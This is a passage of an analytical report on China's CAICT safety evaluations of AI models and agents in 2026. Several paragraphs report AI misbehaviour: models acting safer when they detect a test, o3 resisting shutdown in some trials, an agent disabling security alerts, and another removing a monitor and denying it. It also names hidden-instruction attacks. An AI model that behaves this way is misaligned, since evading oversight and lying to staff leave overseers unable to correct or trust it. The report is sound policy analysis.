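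The disclosures still give outsiders something specific to ask about. Their main weakness is that companies choose what to publish. CAICT proposed future trials and third-party checks to verify that the disclosures are true and that the measures work. For comparison, it counted 20 signatories by September 2025 to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain announced in May 2024. It said these companies had promised to complete specified tests before releasing a model.

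### The 2026 framework

CAICT's 2026 report cites the 2021 white paper as part of its foundation. The white paper started from the properties of a trustworthy system, while the report's new framework, "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵), starts from the organizations that handle the system. The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are development, deployment and use.

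A developer should screen training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and have specialists attack it before release. Whoever deploys the model should check the surrounding software, install filters and test the configuration. Once the model is in use, companies should control access, label AI-generated content and watch for problems such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. They should also decide in advance what risks they will accept, assign responsibility and audit the results.

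This division of duties addresses a practical problem that a list of properties does not. A bank that buys a model from another company may know little about its training data and be unable to change the model, but it can still restrict access and filter the output. The report gives the example of Postal Savings Bank of China, which combines a list of sensitive words with a small model to screen both customers' messages and its system's replies.

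The framework also relies less on a single evaluation before release. CAICT argues that fixed defenses no longer work because models and their uses change too quickly, and that companies must keep assessing a system while it runs. It cites research in which models with strong reasoning behaved more safely when they recognized that they were being tested. This is a serious problem for any label based on a scheduled test. CAICT's suggestions include hiding from the model whether a task is a test and monitoring its written reasoning as well as its final output.

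In 2021 CAICT and JD called for caution in artificial general intelligence research. By 2026 CAICT was citing an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials. It warned that future AI might surpass human intelligence and that nobody could be sure such systems would act in human interests. To address that longer-term risk, it recommended more flexible institutions, international cooperation and research into building safety into models from the start.

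## The 2026 agent evaluations and outside views of CAICT's influence

By July 2026 CAICT was publishing evaluations of AI agents. A chatbot only produces text, but an agent can open files, operate other software and place orders, so a mistake can cause a wrong payment or delete a record. Testers therefore need to check what an agent is allowed to do and whether someone can stop it, as well as the quality of its answers.

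### From "AI Plus" to a company label

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, a plan to spread AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035. It set targets of more than 70% uptake of agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It also called for a sound system for evaluating what AI models can do. Ministries therefore had a reason to want buyers to trust agents quickly, and testing bodies could cite the policy's call for evaluation.

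Three agencies, including MIIT, followed with guidelines on agents in May 2026. The agencies issued them to carry out "AI Plus," according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They wanted standards on quality assessment, security and "trustworthy certification," among other subjects, according to a translation by the China newsletter Sinocism. They supported mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, and left much of the rest to industry self-discipline.

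Gan Xiaobin (甘小斌), deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department, said at CAICT's forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 18 July that the ministry aimed to solve core technical problems, build an open system in which agents can work together, and balance growth with security. The ministry wanted agents used in manufacturing, energy, medicine and transport, 财讯网 reported. At a meeting in Beijing that month, Gan said standards should steer innovation in agents and speed up their use across industries, according to 周.

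Li Wei presented the cloud institute's evaluation scheme for "trusted internet agents" (可信互联网智能体) at the same forum. CAICT had announced its first agent results in Beijing on 8 July, ten days before Gan's speech, so the speech cannot have prompted those tests. The May guidelines are a more plausible trigger, but CAICT had probably started before the guidelines came out, because two months is a short time to design and run a test. The sequence shows that the ministry and its research academy were working toward the same goals, but not that the ministry ordered the evaluation.

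The link from policy to test is easier to see in a smaller program for AI marketing and customer service platforms, which CAICT's CTTL Terminal Labs runs. In its call for the first applicants, CAICT cited "AI Plus" and the May guidelines, named the standard, listed what it would test and gave companies until 30 June 2026 to sign up. The tests include service processes, recommendations, call-center functions and data security. A joint group from CCSA and the China Advertising Association wrote the standard, and its number, T/CCSA 737-2025, dates it to the year before the guidelines. The new policy thus helped CAICT promote an existing standard.

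The cloud institute was also working with companies on technology not ready for a label. At the Beijing forum it began a project to verify systems that observe agents on a network, systems that carry out tasks between agents, and operating systems for agents. The institute wrote the test plan and had already run experiments with a first group of companies, according to 第一财经's *智能体互联网关键系统技术验证工程启动* (2026). Those companies will know the tests well if the project later produces an evaluation.

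### Unisound's three results

Unisound (云知声), a Chinese company known for speech technology, announced three results from the 8 July forum. They appear together in a company release, 千龙网's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026), but they are different kinds of achievement:

| Result | What Unisound did | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Security evaluation for enterprise "Claw-type" agents | Its product 兽牙Claw passed in the first batch | Which attacks it can resist, and whether it is equally safe as a customer sets it up |
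| Trusted-evaluation registration for internet agents | Its document-checking application passed and went on the register | How many errors the application finds or misses |
| Membership of the Agent Open Source Community | The company joined among the first members | Anything about the quality of its products |

"Claw-type" refers to OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose risks had worried the authorities. In March 2026 China's national computer emergency response center and an industry association advised ordinary users to install it on dedicated devices or virtual machines, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026). The evaluation gave suppliers of similar agents a way to reassure business customers.

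Unisound wrote that passing showed its strengths in security management, controlled execution, safe tool use and reliable coordination of business processes. It said 兽牙Claw keeps a full audit trail and runs tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage a program can do. These are sensible protections, but the release includes no test items, score, pass mark or standard number. Customers can't learn from the release, for example, whether the testers checked if an email with hidden instructions could make the agent send a contract to a stranger.

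The registration seems to involve more disclosure. Unisound described what the application does (it lists missing or inconsistent content in technical documents), who uses it, whose model it runs on, which skills it has and whether customers can run it on their own systems. A public register of such facts would help a buyer compare products and know what to ask. It would not support Unisound's statement that the tool reduces errors, for which the company gave no figures. Because the registered application is an office tool, CAICT also seems to use the term "internet agent" broadly.

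As far as the announcement shows, joining the community required no product test. CAICT set up the community through the Cloud Computing Open Source Industry Alliance, the body behind Trusted Cloud in its later years, and members are to collaborate on technology, standards and applications. On the same day, Unisound passed a CAICT evaluation and joined a CAICT-backed group that works on standards. Trusted Cloud had a similar overlap between evaluation and standards work. Unisound called all three "results," which made it easy to mistake membership for a third pass.

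### More detailed tests and a platform for devices

Other agent programs give buyers more information. In October 2026 CAICT published the first results of an evaluation of agents that search software for security flaws. A system from the Chinese security company 360 met 12 requirements covering the variety of targets, the complexity of the tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the findings. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) calls it the first in the country to pass. That is good publicity for 360, but buyers would learn more from the number of real flaws the system found and false alarms it raised.

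In June, CAICT, the state news site Xinhuanet and other organizations published a guide that sorts AI assistants into five security levels, according to *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026). The levels run from basic compliance (L1) to defense against advanced, persistent attackers (L5). Evaluators review documents, check settings, try to break in and test the security of business functions. The guide also sets rules by sector. For example, a person must check any financial operation that moves money, and medical advice must not replace a licensed doctor's.

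A grade is more useful than a pass because a hospital can ask for a higher level than an office that only needs help with meeting notes. But the guide has its own conflict of interest. It recommends that assistants draw on an authoritative source of knowledge, and the example its drafting team had in mind was material from Xinhua, Xinhuanet's parent.

CAICT's East China branch launched a separate test platform, 申智 ("Shenzhi"), at the July forum in Shanghai. It tests the security and abilities of agents on devices such as phones and computers and follows a national standard for grading how intelligent a device is. ITBear's *信通院“申智”平台发布 京东工业携智能体加速产业AI规模化落地* (2026) describes the platform as neutral and independent, but Huawei, Lenovo, Midea and other companies that make or use such products are helping to build it. One of these partners, JD Industrial, used the launch to promote its own agents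 and said a team of 27 had cut labor costs by over 80%, a figure the platform had not tested.

Rules for device agents may not stay voluntary for long. In November, 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) said in its headline that agents pre-installed on phones would need a "certificate to work." If regulators make the certificate a legal condition of sale, phone makers will have to have their agents tested.

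### Influence on rules

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, attended the Shanghai conference and described China's AI safety testing in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). He wrote that China has no single counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute but is assembling a network of laboratories, governance institutes, standards organizations and evaluators. He mentions CAICT once, as a standards body.

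Triolo described the Shanghai AI Laboratory as having the leading technical role. The laboratory builds large models and runs OpenCompass, a system covering hundreds of benchmarks. Tsinghua University and an institute led by the researcher Zeng Yi work more on defining the risks and the international standards. CAICT's single mention in a conference report suggests that a well-informed visitor in 2026 associated it with standards more than with testing the most advanced models. The single mention is weak evidence that CAICT matters little, especially since CAICT has its own safety benchmark.

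Triolo also found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. CAICT's voluntary evaluations have the same limits.

Bodies other than CAICT led the drafting of the main agent standards of 2026, though CAICT staff may have contributed. In June the standards authorities published a seven-part national series, GB/Z 185-2026, on how agents identify, find and communicate with each other and use tools. More than 70 organizations helped draft it, and 周's report connects it with CESI and the AI subcommittee of TC28. On 1 July the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued security guidelines for deploying and using agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

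CAICT has competition even within the ministry's network. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reports that another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, recruited companies to build a new safety benchmark for AI models because it found that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. This is an indirect criticism of existing schemes, including CAICT's, though the centre also had an interest in justifying its own benchmark.

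CESI and CAICT described the state of agent standards differently. CESI's vice president Fan Kefeng said the new national series set minimum capabilities for agents. In *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*, 祝 (2026) reported that CAICT's vice president Wang Zhiqin said networks of agents were at an early stage and the industry was still working out the technology, standards and business models. Wang's description fits the series' legal status better, since "GB/Z" marks a non-binding guiding technical document.

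CAICT has more visible influence over voluntary rules. On 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, it joined Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin and others in launching a self-discipline pact for agents, with 20 founding organizations and eight sets of measures. *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？* (崔, 2026) reported that the pact called for assessing risks in advance, monitoring agents during use and having a way to cut off any that behave abnormally. The pact fits the May guidelines' preference for self-discipline. CAICT can get rival companies to agree on such commitments, but the published account of the pact includes no penalty for breaking them.

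### Influence on purchasing

Customers are beginning to ask for evidence of security. *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites a survey by the research firm Gartner that found 8% of corporate AI tenders require a red-team report, up from 1.6% a year earlier. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Customers also want limits on what an agent can access, records of what it does, and verifiable controls.

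The Gartner figures suggest where demand may grow, but they cover red-team reports and don't measure how many buyers ask for a CAICT label. A CAICT pass may help a supplier reassure a customer, but a customer who wants a red-team report needs to see the attacks and the results. Unisound's bare announcement would not meet that requirement.

CAICT presents its evaluations as a help to buyers. In its call for customer service platforms, CAICT said companies need to know whether a platform's functions are complete and its human review and security are sound, when they choose a product and when they accept the finished system. This is reasonable, particularly for a small company that can't test an agent itself. Buyers' records would show whether the evaluations help in practice: how many tenders give points for an agent label, and whether labeled products fail acceptance checks less often. The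 call includes no such figures, and the program was still recruiting its first applicants.

### Influence on safety practice

There is even less evidence that CAICT changes how companies handle safety. Alvin Graylin, a colleague of Triolo's who also visited the conference, found that China's leading AI laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority, which is a reason to expect CAICT's effect to be modest. Developers follow the government's rules and already consider them a burden. Regulators still pay most attention to information security and political content.

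Graylin's account relies on conversations with unnamed people, and Triolo was more optimistic about the safety community as a whole. If Graylin is right about the laboratories, a voluntary test will change their behavior mainly when a regulator or an important customer requires it. The same laboratories may sign commitments through AIIA, but signing is easier than delaying a product to fix it.

Some companies acted on agent risks before CAICT had published any agent results. In March 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, issued internal rules for OpenClaw that listed five risks, including hidden instructions, data theft and malicious plugins. The company told staff to avoid running such tools in core production systems and to use its own controlled version, according to TechNode's *ByteDance issues internal OpenClaw security rules, launches ByteClaw* (2026). A large company with its own security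 team has reasons to set such rules even without a label.

CAICT's tests could still matter for smaller suppliers, who may not realize they need an audit trail or a sandbox until they read the requirements. To show that this happens, CAICT would have to publish what products lacked when they entered the evaluation and what their makers changed to pass. Unisound's release doesn't mention any fault that the company fixed for the evaluation.

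### The case for testing and its critics

The June guide argues that grades let buyers match a product to the risk of the job, give regulators something they can check, and avoid forcing one standard on every product. Without a shared test, a customer can rely only on the supplier's claims. A voluntary scheme can start well before the authorities agree on binding rules, and it can change quickly, which is valuable when a product like OpenClaw becomes a national concern within weeks.

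In its 2026 safety report, however, CAICT accepted that companies must keep assessing a system while it runs. Agents make this more pressing, because a pass in July is little evidence of how an agent will behave in October if it has since gained a new model and three new plugins. Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said at the time of the November pact that agents differ from ordinary apps because they learn, change and may call on other agents. He therefore recommended checks before use, audits of behavior during use and a way to trace afterward what had happened, 崔 reported.

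张 argues that buyers can't rely on an agent's own reports, citing an incident at OpenAI in which an agent turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team during an internal task. In a separate case, an agent removed a monitoring system and then denied it when staff asked. An evaluator would have to check that the agent can't disable its controls, which requires deeper access than reading a supplier's documents or trying the finished product. 张 points to Anthropic, which gave six researchers from the evaluation group METR the same access as employees.

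Liu Zhiyuan (刘知远), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, made a broader criticism in the newspaper 光明日报 in November 2026. Liu's *建立以实践为标准的人工智能评价体系* (2026) is about AI evaluation in general and does not mention CAICT. Liu wrote that tests of whether AI can complete particular tasks are now common but lack unified standards and methods, and that measures of what AI contributes to an industry or the country are scarcer.

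The Xinhuanet guide has five levels for agents, the device platform has its own grades, and the Shanghai AI industry association drafted another method for grading and testing agents, *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法* (2026). A supplier can choose the scheme that suits it best, and a buyer can't easily compare a grade from one with a pass from another.

Liu proposes judging AI by its results in real use. Evaluators should look at the whole system, including the customer's data, business rules, software and human reviewers, because the same model can do well in one company and badly in another. A rural clinic, for example, needs to know whether an AI system understands the local dialect, which a general ranking will probably not show. Testing should continue through purchase, trial and operation. In high-risk fields, Liu would require a controlled trial before entry and then monitor the system with real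 operating data.

This standard is harder to meet than a CAICT pass and takes longer to apply, but a buyer would learn more from it. A first-time buyer has no results of its own, and another company's results may not carry over to different data and staff. An evaluation before purchase can at least screen out products that lack basic protections. The buyer could then use Liu's approach to judge whether the remaining products are worth keeping.

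Organizations like CAICT could also have a role in Liu's plan. Industry bodies would lead the work in each field, and large companies and specialist institutions would help build banks of real tasks. The organizers would remove private information from the tasks and measure cost as well as success. They would also keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, which would make it harder for developers to train for the test. But the large companies that help build a task bank would also want to sell products tested on it, so the organizers would have to avoid testing each company's products on tasks it supplied.
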